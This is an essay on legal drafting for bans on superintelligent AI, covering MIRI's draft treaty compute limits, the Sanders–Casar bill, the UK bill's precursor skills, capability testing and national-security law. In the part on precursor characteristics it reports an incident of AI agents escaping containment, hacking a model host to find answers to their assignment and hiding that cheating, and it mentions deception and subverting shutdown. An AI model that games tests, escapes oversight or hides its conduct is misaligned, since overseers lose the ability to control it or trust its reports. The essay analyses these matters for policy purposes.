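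To address this problem, Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty says that the Coalition Technical Body "may authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ under oversight, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. The first text required two-thirds of the Executive Council to vote for each exception. In the revised text, an exception stands unless a council member vetoes it, which is somewhat easier for applicants.

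Evo 2's developers could therefore have applied for an exception, but they would not have been entitled to one. Their model was trained on DNA from bacteria, plants and animals as well as people, so it is at least as much basic biology as medical technology, and the article does not name basic science. If GraphCast's training run had exceeded the limit, its developers would have had to apply under the general category of safe activities. The article does not define "safe" or set a deadline for a decision, and either the United States or China could block the exception.

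The list of approved techniques is another obstacle, because it applies to every run above 10²² and the clause on exceptions does not clearly lift it. Evo 2 used a new design, StripedHyena 2, which NVIDIA, one of the project's partners, describes as training significantly faster than the transformer, the design behind most language models. The Technical Body could add StripedHyena 2 to the list. But a faster design for learning from long sequences of DNA may also work on long sequences of text, so the same code could provide the faster training that the drafters are trying to prevent.

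The draft would restrict the next generation of models much more than existing ones. People could continue to use Evo 2's public weights. A hospital could also train the larger version on about 40 billion more letters of DNA before it reached 10²² FLOP and had to report the training. That is probably ample data for specialising the model in a group of cancer genes.

The draft needs a clearer rule for repeated training. The AI Act counts the cumulative computing used to train a model, but MIRI's definitions leave unclear whether ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP count as one. Inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could refuse the later ones, but the developer would have a reasonable legal argument against the refusal.

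### How better methods weaken the limit

For the pace of algorithmic progress, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, uses an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing required for a given performance falls about threefold each year. On that assumption, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years. To find when it drops to 10²², one solves 3ᵗ = 100:

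*t* = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

By then, the 16-chip cluster could do in two weeks what now takes it four years. How long this takes depends heavily on how fast the computing requirement falls, which is uncertain. If the requirement halved each year, the same fall would take 6.6 years, and if it dropped tenfold each year, it would take two.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

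The parties could lower the limit every year, as Miotti proposed. To keep pace with a threefold improvement each year, the limit would have to fall to 10²³ in about two years, which would catch models like the smaller Evo 2. In a little over four years it would fall to 10²² and catch GraphCast. Scientists might be able to do the same work with less computing by then, but savings found in language models will not necessarily carry over to models of weather or proteins.

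A limit might still help if it slowed the discovery of better methods, since researchers need computing for their experiments. Barnett tested this by listing 36 innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adding up the computing that the original papers reported. About half needed no more than eight H100s. The experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017 used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could now perform in under an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which their inventors could check without training a whole model.

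This probably understates how much computing an innovation takes. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and Barnett could not see the private work of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Among the innovations that needed significant computing, the amount also grew by a factor of about two and a half each year. If that continued, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a limit would slow research more than the historical figures suggest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also points out that some ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a researcher without many chips may not know which ideas to trust.

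However, researchers with less computing would probably use it more carefully, and might look for methods that suit small models. Barnett and Scher helped to write MIRI's draft, and their findings favour its approach. Still, the evidence is enough to show that a computing limit would not stop algorithmic progress, though nobody can say how much it would slow that progress.

### The research ban and its alternatives

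MIRI's drafters added their research ban partly because of this progress, and partly because they worry that a limit on chips would offer little protection against new kinds of AI that need far less computing than today's. But the ban would also be hard to enforce on research that uses few chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world, so inspectors who cannot see the experiments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

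Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the link between computing and risk changes too quickly for a fixed computing threshold. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and taking other measures of risk into account. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who are more favourable to thresholds, would use them as a first filter to select models for closer examination. This approach suits a regulator who can test a finished model and order changes, but is less useful to people who fear that the finished model could escape human control.

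A treaty could instead borrow the European condition and prohibit runs above 10²⁴ only for models that generate language, or images and video from text. Evo 2 and ESM3 would then be legal. Inspectors could still monitor every run above 10²² to confirm that a supposed genome model was learning from genomes. The condition would miss a dangerous system that did not use language. The Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities, which suggests that this gap is small at present. A treaty meant to last for decades would have to allow for that to change. The condition would also not address algorithmic progress.

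The Commission has said it may eventually use benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), and Miotti's draft would let individual states add rules based on test results or dangerous abilities. Such rules would not penalise a scientific model just for being large, and they could catch a dangerous model trained with little computing power. The parties would first have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and how to recognise them in time.

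## Writing "capabilities" so that it can be applied

Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but they have to infer an AI system's abilities from tests. A rule about abilities has to specify which ones matter, how strong they must be, and whether a system counts as having an ability that nobody has yet gotten it to demonstrate.

### The American bill and the models on sale

On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a forthcoming bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The summary by Sanders and Casar gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers any AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for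 instance by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The bill that they introduced on 23 September seems to be narrower. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti describes one that "exceeds" human ability, so matching people would no longer be enough. Both accounts mention the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment, and neither mentions the US government or easy modification. Both journalists may be paraphrasing, though, and a court would go by the bill's exact words. The sponsors have also varied their own description. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders' office described systems that "surpass human intelligence", along with any that have "dangerous abilities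 like subverting shutdown commands".

These small changes could decide whether a product is legal. Suppose an official lists 100 kinds of mental work, and a model equals or beats an ordinary adult at 70 of them but clearly beats the adult at only 45. The summary's wording covers the model because 70 is surely a "broad range", but the later wording does not because 45 is not "most". If the official compares the model with specialists instead, it might equal them at 30, and lawyers could argue about whether that is a broad range. If the official then splits programming into twenty separate tasks, the model's total rises even though the model has not changed. Drafters who want a predictable answer have to attach the list of tasks and specify which people the model is compared with.

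The strongest models on sale in late 2026 write software, translate, summarise contracts and solve university mathematics problems better than most adults. Under the 3 September wording, they probably count as superintelligent, because an unqualified "human" most naturally means an ordinary person. The later wording is more open to dispute, because a developer could argue that "most domains" includes managing a building site or running a research group for a year, and that nobody has shown that a model does these better than people.

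The sponsors do not seem to want to ban current products. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". But the ban covers deployment as well as development, so a court's reading of "human" could affect a hospital that uses a general-purpose assistant to draft discharge letters.

A definition based on capabilities is much less likely to catch a specialised scientific model. The larger Evo 2, which the MIRI draft would have prohibited for its size, comes nowhere near matching people across a broad range of tasks. It would also fall outside the American pause on advanced AI, which Stan reports would start at 10²⁵ operations.

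Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued in November that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The best support for this is a third part of the bill, which Casar told reporters would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

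Current systems have shown at least one of these. The sponsors' announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide the cheating. Much simpler programs can deceive people too, since any good poker program bluffs. A programming assistant with permission to edit its own settings is arguably capable of self-modification.

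Stan instead describes the same item as a warning sign for the new department to watch for. If the characteristics only prompt officials to look more closely, their breadth does little harm, because an official can quickly rule out the poker program. If they were grounds for a ban, they would cover a lot of ordinary software. A drafter should give the two lists different names and consequences.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, suggests one way to narrow the comparison with people. According to the legislative tracker Congress Docket, the bill's definition of superintelligence lists long-term autonomous operation alongside superhuman cognitive performance. A ban that required both would not cover an assistant that outscores professors in exams but cannot work unattended for long.

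### Defining superintelligence by what it could destroy

The MIRI draft agreement avoids comparing AI with ordinary people. The first text, on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines superintelligence as any AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The second American definition works in much the same way, but the September summary made it less clear by referring to "undermining" the US government. Someone could read that phrase as covering a system able to run a damaging disinformation campaign.

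A ban on AI that could destroy humanity would not catch a tumour-detection program, but nobody can safely test whether a system falls under it. Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who has worked for technology companies, sets out this objection in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as people at most mental work, but Hernandez had noticed campaigners defining it as whatever AI companies might build that could lead to human extinction. She argues that "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce" a law, so the law has to act before the harm, which it cannot do if its category depends on the final outcome.

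The objection holds as a point about proof, but taken literally it goes too far. MIRI's definition depends on what a system *could* do, which is true or false before anything happens, and laws often ban objects, such as explosives, for the power they have. A chemist can test an explosive by setting off a small sample, but an inspector has no small-scale test for the ability to destroy humanity. The inspector would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, and the definition does not name any.

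Hernandez would ban the lesser abilities directly, with liability that does not depend on intent. She points out that European data protection law fines companies for poor security even without a deliberate breach, and that American export law penalises the unlicensed supply of restricted software regardless of the supplier's intent. Her examples of what an AI threshold might cover are autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale, and systematic deception.

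She also explains why vague wording would do more damage here than in ordinary criminal law, where society can tolerate a wrong verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. She expected an AI ban to resemble product safety law, with fines that companies could treat as a cost of business while their lawyers kept them technically compliant, as they do with tax. The British and American bills both include prison sentences, so their penalties go further than she predicted.

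Her models for good drafting are nuclear thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a missile capacity of 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. These are less like legal limits than she suggests. International inspectors use the kilogram figures to determine how large a loss they must be able to detect, but states may not divert smaller amounts to weapons either. The missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. Still, the negotiators knew from physics roughly how much material a bomb needs, and AI researchers cannot supply an equivalent figure.

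One reader commented under the essay that a campaign slogan need not be a statute. Supporters of the American assault weapons ban used that name and left the details to the text of the law, which listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. Hernandez agreed, but said that campaigners need a better answer once a legislator asks exactly what they want to prohibit.

Another reader used the same law to argue against her, saying that many of its listed features had more to do with a military appearance than with danger, and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The reader concluded that precise wording had failed to serve the aim of reducing gun deaths, and preferred that the leaders of the United States and China forbid a long list of activities and any new route to superintelligence that the list had missed. Hernandez answered that companies instruct their lawyers to find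 a way around whatever the parties sign. A third contributor suggested starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since waiting for a perfect one uses up time.

The second reader found a real weakness in Hernandez's position, because a sharp threshold on the wrong ability would give companies certainty without making anyone safer. The catch-all remedy, however, brings back the vagueness she complained of. Starting with broad wording and narrowing it later sounds sensible for a national regulator, but it is riskier in a treaty, where a party that benefits from the broad wording may be able to block the change.

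MIRI's draft combines an outcome definition with numerical limits and links the two with a presumption. Development that breaks the computing limits without authorisation from the treaty's agency "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector therefore only has to count operations and check for a permit, and nobody has to prove that a particular training run could have ended in disaster. When a reader pointed out that such proposals mostly rely on computing limits, Hernandez accepted that her claim had been too broad and said she had been thinking of campaign material.

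If the protein scientists who developed ESM3, a model just over the limit, had trained it without permission under the treaty, the presumption would have required the parties to assume that the scientists were trying to build a superintelligence. The article does not say whether they could rebut this. Drafters could easily let a developer do so by showing inspectors the training data, while keeping a lesser penalty for breaking the limit. The presumption also does not apply below the limit, where a team could stay if it found a far more efficient method. An inspector who wanted to call that team's model a superintelligence would have to rely on the untestable definition.

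### The British test, step by step

The UK bill comes closest to what Hernandez recommends. It defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do to national security, but it also names abilities that would count as warning signs well before that point. ControlAI's published draft sets out these abilities in a series of definitions, each of which affects how much ordinary work the bill covers.

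It begins with the term "AI system", meaning one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or surroundings "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". A spam filter that learns from its users' complaints clearly fits. A tumour-detection program whose weights stay fixed after training fits if adapting means responding differently to different scans, but not if it means continuing to learn. Most large language models also have fixed weights when people use them, so a court would probably choose the wider reading to avoid defeating the bill's purpose. On that reading, the definition excludes little besides conventional software.

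The bill's term for these warning signs is "precursor skills". A minister would specify the skills in regulations. Under the draft, the minister must include four and may add more with Parliament's approval.

| Precursor skill | What the system can do independently | Ordinary work close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Gain unauthorised access to computer systems or networks | Security testing |
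| Financial resource acquisition | Obtain or direct enough money, credit or revenue to acquire services, staff or other resources | Automated investing |
| High-risk technology development | Design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial public risk | Engineering of cars and drones |
| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into actions likely to cause serious harm | Research on online fraud |

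The financial skill has no minimum sum, so a program that invests £500 for a student society appears to qualify, because it controls enough money to buy some services. The technology skill includes vehicles and robotic systems "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every car. Judges often interpret an item on a list by looking at the items around it, which here are weapons, so a court might limit the clause to something like armed vehicles. The drafters could make this limit explicit by adding a word or two.

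The manipulation clause is more carefully written. It excludes expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects, and it applies only if the kind of action being urged does not materially limit the system's power to persuade. A sales chatbot that could only persuade people to buy overpriced insurance would probably fall outside it. But a health service that trained a chatbot to persuade people to stop smoking, take their medicine and attend appointments might be building a general ability to persuade, and a test of that ability might not distinguish helpful advice from harmful advice.

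The system must have each skill "independently". A person's involvement makes no difference if it is nominal, or if the person only supplies access and follows the system's instructions. The test is what the system is capable of doing without meaningful human control, so a company could not avoid the rule by making an employee approve each step of an attack that the system could have completed alone. But this also means that careful supervision does not take a system outside the definition.

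Developers would have to take precautions against any "material improvement" in a precursor skill. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would, on the evidence reasonably available at the time, consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. "Meaningful" is hardly clearer than "material", so the test depends on the expert's judgment. Regulations may set thresholds and methods of evaluation, but these are not conclusive evidence, so a developer who stays under a threshold could still lose in court.

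The draft gives "material" this meaning only for the section on precautions. The more serious offence of facilitating superintelligence also refers to a material improvement in a precursor skill, but it cites the section defining the skills, which does not mention the expert. A judge would probably borrow the definition from the precautions section, but nobody should have to guess at the meaning in a law that carries a life sentence. The drafters could fix this with one cross-reference.

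They should also specify the baseline for measuring improvement. The expert judges the increase in "the AI system's" own capacity, which suggests a comparison with an earlier version of the same system. By that measure, a student who raises a weak model's success rate from 2 per cent to 10 per cent has made a large improvement, even if anyone can download a model that succeeds half the time. A leading company could release a long series of versions, none of them meaningfully better than the last, and end up with a far more dangerous system.

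Under the last and broadest duty, regulations must make developers identify and manage abilities that are not precursor skills themselves but are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in one, because they share techniques or underlying competence with it. Programming helps with breaking into computers, planning helps with making money, and a good understanding of people helps with manipulating them. It is hard to think of a useful improvement to a general-purpose model that this duty would not cover.

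The draft contains some safeguards against excess. The minister must make each developer's burden proportionate to the risk, publish reasons for thinking the precautions go no further than the threats require, and review that reasoning at least every six months. "Manage" can also mean something as mild as keeping records. These safeguards make the duty tolerable for a national regulator with a large staff. A treaty would need either a body that could do the same for dozens of countries or a much shorter list of abilities that transfer.

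### A flaw-finder for defenders

Suppose a hospital's software team takes a public language model with 30 billion weights and trains it on a billion tokens of code and old security reports. The team wants to find flaws in its patient-records system before criminals do. The training takes about 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

The model is an AI system under the British draft. Its first version marks suspicious lines of code and explains what might be wrong, and an engineer investigates. The model probably lacks the cybersecurity attack skill, because a person does most of the work between finding a flaw and gaining access.

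The engineers soon find that most of the warnings are false alarms. To reduce them, they train the model to write attack code and run it against a test copy of the records system, rewarding it whenever an attack works. The hospital owns the copy, so every break-in is authorised, but the same ability would work just as well on somebody else's server. If the model can go from reading the code to entering the system without help, it has the precursor skill independently, even if the hospital makes an engineer approve each attempt.

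Whether the team has made a material improvement depends on which expert judges it. Say the model broke into 8 of 40 test systems before this training and 12 of 40 afterwards. One expert might call this rise from 20 to 30 per cent meaningful. Another might call it noise, or point out that better models are already available to download.

The team could argue that it designed the training to find flaws, not to improve an attack skill. That would be hard to defend after the team had rewarded successful break-ins, and the draft rules out a defence of good intentions. Even if the improvement was too small to matter, the regulations would be an obstacle, because they must include measures to ensure that training does not reward behaviour contributing to a precursor skill. The team might then return to its first version, which only marks suspicious code. But the ability to find flaws obviously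 transfers to attacking, so the team would still have to identify and manage it.

The other drafts would affect the same project differently. It falls below MIRI's computing limits, so it would need no permission unless the separate restrictions on research applied. It does not approach human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the American comparison with people would not cover it. But Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, including "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", from frontier systems. That could cover a larger company that built the same tool from a leading model.

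Changing the baseline would solve most of the hospital's problem. If the British draft counted an improvement only when a system surpassed the best one publicly available on a fixed date, the hospital and nearly all student projects could continue. Many more people could then bring their models up to that level, and some would use them for crime, but the added danger seems small because anyone can already download the best public model.

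### What tests can and cannot supply

A benchmark lets people compare models and follow progress over time, and it can turn "good at breaking into computers" into a number. The hospital's result shows how uncertain that number may be. If one treats the two rounds as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 40 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.096

The usual 95 per cent range is about twice that in each direction, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 29. With 400 test systems and the same success rates, the range would narrow to a rise of between 4 and 16 points. A larger test can establish that the model has improved, but deciding whether 10 points is a "meaningful" improvement means deciding how much risk to accept. The drafters should do that themselves instead of leaving it to an expert witness.

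A threshold in the regulations would record that decision but create practical problems. Developers can train a model on the answers to public tasks, or train it to fail them, but if the tasks are secret, a developer cannot check whether a system is legal before an inspector tests it. A treaty body could publish sample tasks and keep the scored ones secret, as examination boards do. It would also have to replace the tasks regularly, because a test that every strong model passes can't show which is stronger.

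Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Statisticians describe this with a common factor, a single figure for general ability that accounts for as much of the pattern as possible. In its simplest form the relation is

*s* = *a* + *b* × *g* + *e*

Here *s* is a model's score on one test and *g* is its general ability. *a* reflects how easy the test is, *b* is how strongly the score depends on *g*, and *e* is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test. If *b* is large for a test of break-ins, a developer who raises *g* by training on mathematics will also raise the break-in score without using any security data. The British drafters' clause on transferable gains addresses this case.

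The correlation does not prove that such transfer happens. Large developers give their newest models more computing power and more of every kind of data at once, so all the scores would rise together even if no skill helped any other. Testing for transfer requires training a model on one skill and then retesting it on another. A minister could require that experiment before adding an ability to the list of those that transfer, which would keep the list from growing to cover everything.

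If American drafters replaced "a broad range of domains or tasks" with *g*, the general factor of ability, they would still have to choose the tests used to measure it. "Human level" would also have no obvious position on the scale, because people's abilities do not cluster in the same way as a model's. A model can do better than a professor in an examination but fail at something a child finds easy.

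All of these methods measure what a model did under particular conditions. People can often get more out of the same model later by giving it better instructions, connecting it to other software, letting it try many times or training it a little further. Suppose that a model breaks into a given system on 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

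1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The attacker will know which attempt worked and needs only one success, so the same model has a success rate of 5 per cent or 92 per cent depending on how many tries the testers allow. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, which lowers the second figure, but drafters still have to specify the number of tries.

Further training can matter even more. One reader who replied to Hernandez recalled how quickly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had spread. About four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early example, university researchers could add the ability to an existing model for less than $5,000. A treaty that used the American phrase "can easily be modified" would have to treat the original model as already having the ability, which nobody could have known when it was released. A budget would be clearer than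 "easily". The treaty could require testers to spend up to a stated sum on further training and tools, and to judge the model by the best result they obtain.

Even then, a poor score would not prove that the ability was absent, since somebody else might find a better method the following month. OpenAI ran into this limit in August 2026, when it announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. Bilge (2026) adds in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for ControlAI, that OpenAI then dismantled the team responsible for such assessments, according to the Financial Times. A treaty therefore could not safely depend on developers to do the testing.

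If nobody can rule out an ability, a prosecutor who had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt would probably lose, while a licensing authority that required the developer to show its absence would refuse permission. Capability wording is therefore better suited to deciding who needs an inspection or a licence than to defining a crime. Using it this way is also fairer to researchers, who usually learn what a model can do only after training it. The hospital team could reasonably accept a rule requiring it to stop and call an inspector if its model breaks into more than half of the test systems. If the same result were an offence, the team could not be sure of obeying the law, because it would not know the result until the training was over.

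## Writing "security threat" so that it has limits

Drafters can avoid arguing about tests of intelligence if they define superintelligence by what it threatens, as ControlAI's draft of the UK bill does. Under that draft, an AI system counts as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities in their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

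With this wording, nobody has to decide which human abilities to measure, or whose. It also suits governments, which already have powers to act quickly on security grounds, such as export controls and secrecy rules. They can apply some of these powers to AI without a new law.

The disadvantage of the word "security" is that governments can interpret it broadly. They have applied it to steel tariffs and to a student's computer code, and judges are often reluctant to overrule them. Ministers can also keep their reasons secret. In February 2026 a British minister told MPs that Parliament could scrutinise security directions under a new cyber security bill, even redacted ones. A letter nine days later said that the government would show Parliament the directions by default, except where national security prevented it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information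 Systems) Bill* (2026).

### What the British definition covers

The word "can" sets no minimum likelihood. A prosecutor could argue that a system "can" cause serious damage even if it would do so only after a hostile state had stolen it and spent a year adapting it. The same draft requires that a system be able to exercise precursor skills independently, but this definition has no such condition, so a program that does nothing until a person uses it could count as a superintelligence.

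The draft does not define "serious damage" to security. The phrase would surely cover a coup, and it might cover the exposure of a few intelligence officers or a day without air defence radar. "Circumvent" is the easiest of the five verbs to satisfy. A driver can circumvent the police by taking another road, while only something formidable could neutralise an army.

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, shows how these words work together. Suppose a university team trains an AI system to look for weaknesses in ciphers, as cryptographers do to learn which ciphers to trust. The system finds a way to read messages protected by a cipher that the armed forces also use. An enemy with the program could read military orders, which is serious damage on any reading. GCHQ, one of the intelligence services, helps to protect government communications, so a prosecutor could say that the program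 does its damage by rendering GCHQ ineffective. It would be no defence that the team wanted to get the cipher repaired. Yet the program might only be able to break ciphers.

The definition also doesn't specify what equipment, how many copies or which user a court should assume, and whether software counts as a security threat depends almost entirely on those assumptions. A mountain rescue service might want a drone that steers by comparing camera images with a map, because satellite signals are poor in deep valleys. The same software would keep the drone on course when soldiers jammed satellite signals to protect a base, so it can circumvent the armed forces. It does no serious damage in one drone carrying a first-aid kit, but it might in a thousand drones carrying explosives.

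A judge would probably resist both prosecutions. English courts sometimes let the ordinary meaning of a defined term influence how they read its definition, and nobody would ordinarily call a rescue drone a superintelligence. But a university's lawyers have to advise the team before any judge rules, and the offence can carry a life sentence.

The ban also binds the Crown, so it would apply to government scientists. This fits the drafters' aim, since a superintelligence built by the Ministry of Defence could be as dangerous as one built by a company. But the ministry also works on systems to defeat enemy air defences, and many of those could presumably defeat British ones if stolen. The draft contains no exemption for defence research, which could make ministers reluctant to support it.

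A treaty could not copy the definition unchanged, because it would have to protect more than one country. If its drafters wrote "the security of any party", the threshold would depend on the least defended member, and a system able to overwhelm the police of a small island state would count as a superintelligence everywhere. If they wrote "the security of all the parties", a system able to overthrow most of the world's governments could remain legal because it could not defeat the American one.

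### The kill switch amendment

In June 2026, three months before he introduced the UK bill, Alex Sobel proposed a different test in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The amendment would let ministers obtain the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network was already compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk".

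The amendment defines that risk as a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to certain harms, including large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, severe, large-scale harm to human life, and "significant degradation" of Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities. The last of these is nearly as open-ended as the wording in the later bill.

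This test would not apply to the cryptanalysts or the rescue service unless something went badly wrong, but it would come too late to prevent a superintelligence. It also covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a company could keep a far more dangerous system in its laboratory and the test would not apply. And because the AI need only have "contributed to" the compromise, the power could cover an ordinary chatbot that had helped a criminal write part of an attack program.

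The last subsection of the amendment described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* lists topics for a report to Parliament every six months. One topic is progress towards AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", with so-called superintelligent AI given as an example. ControlAI's paper quotes these words and says the amendment "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so, which overstates what the text does. No power or offence depends on the phrase. As a definition, it would still be narrower than the one in the bill, because a system would have to do all three things, and do the first without human help. The cipher-breaking program would not meet this definition, since it has no means of escaping anyone's oversight.

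The Commons debated the cyber security bill on 16 June and passed it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments that MPs voted on that day, and Sobel's is not among them. In the House of Lords, Baroness Neville-Jones then raised much the same question about the word "can". The bill defined a cyber "incident" to include events capable of having an adverse effect. Her amendment, as UK Parliament published it, would limit the definition to events likely to have one.

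### How far judges defer

British courts have generally avoided defining national security. In a 1984 case about trade unions at GCHQ, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a government relying on national security must produce evidence that security was really its reason. Once it has done so, the courts leave ministers to decide how much weight security deserves.

The court went further in 2001, in the case of Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani cleric. The Home Secretary wanted to deport him for allegedly supporting militants on the Indian subcontinent. A specialist tribunal had required a fairly direct link between such activity and harm to Britain or its citizens. The Lords held that violence against another state could endanger British security indirectly, and that the minister could act as a precaution. If judges read the UK bill the same way, an AI system that mainly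 threatened an ally could still count as damaging "the security of the United Kingdom".

Both cases concerned decisions by ministers. Judges have also restricted what defendants may argue in criminal trials, where a jury should have more freedom. In 1962 the Lords upheld the convictions of anti-nuclear campaigners who had planned to block the runway of an air base. The Official Secrets Act made it an offence to approach such a place for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State". The campaigners wanted to present evidence that Britain would be safer without nuclear weapons, and the courts refused to hear it.

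No national court has authority over a treaty, so governments often try to judge security threats for themselves. The main trade agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". Lawyers call such a clause self-judging if the state alone decides whether the conditions are met.

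A WTO panel ruled on this clause for the first time in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping lorries and trains from crossing their shared border on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the clause and argued that the panel therefore had no power to examine the restrictions. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not judge the matter.

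The panel's reasoning in WTO (2019) depends largely on its finding that the words "which it considers" do not apply to the list of circumstances in the same sentence. That list exists to limit a member's discretion, and it would have no effect if each member could decide whether an emergency existed. The panel therefore treated the existence of an emergency as a question of fact. Armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability around a state could qualify, but ordinary political or economic disputes would not.

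The panel left the rest mostly to the state. A member may generally define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith and describes them clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from war, the more the member has to explain. Its measures need only be a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia won on this test. By December 2016 the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and the panel found Russia's rather evasive account of its interests "minimally satisfactory".

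The United States later lost on the same clause. In December 2022, four panels rejected its security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, in cases brought by China, Turkey, Norway and Switzerland, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO panels reject U.S. national security claims for Section 232 tariffs*. The United States kept the tariffs. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Loses Cases on Section 232 Tariffs, USMCA Auto Rules* quotes an American spokesman as saying that the country "will not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels".

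For an AI treaty, this matters most when a member wants to exempt itself. A government that believed a rival was close to building superintelligence might claim that its security required it to build it first. If the treaty contained a clause like the WTO's, a panel could ask whether there was an emergency, but it could not easily reject the government's choice of response, and the government might ignore the ruling.

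### Bomb designs and ciphers

The United States has twice used security law to restrict scientific information on a large scale. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government had released it. People called this information "born secret" because the restriction applied as soon as somebody thought of it, even if that person had never seen a classified document.

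This category was more specific than "security", but it still caught civilian work. Around 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to a private company, KMS Industries, that hoped to generate power by compressing pellets of hydrogen with lasers. This process shares some physics with a hydrogen bomb. The company could continue only under an agreement with the commission.

The best-known test of the Act came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The Act allowed the government to seek a court order against anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe that the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted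 that the article did not give instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster.

The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional, so the case is weak authority for either side. It does suggest that a court may accept a restriction on ideas when the subject is narrow and the feared harm is enormous. It also shows that an injunction achieves little when other people can work out the same information.

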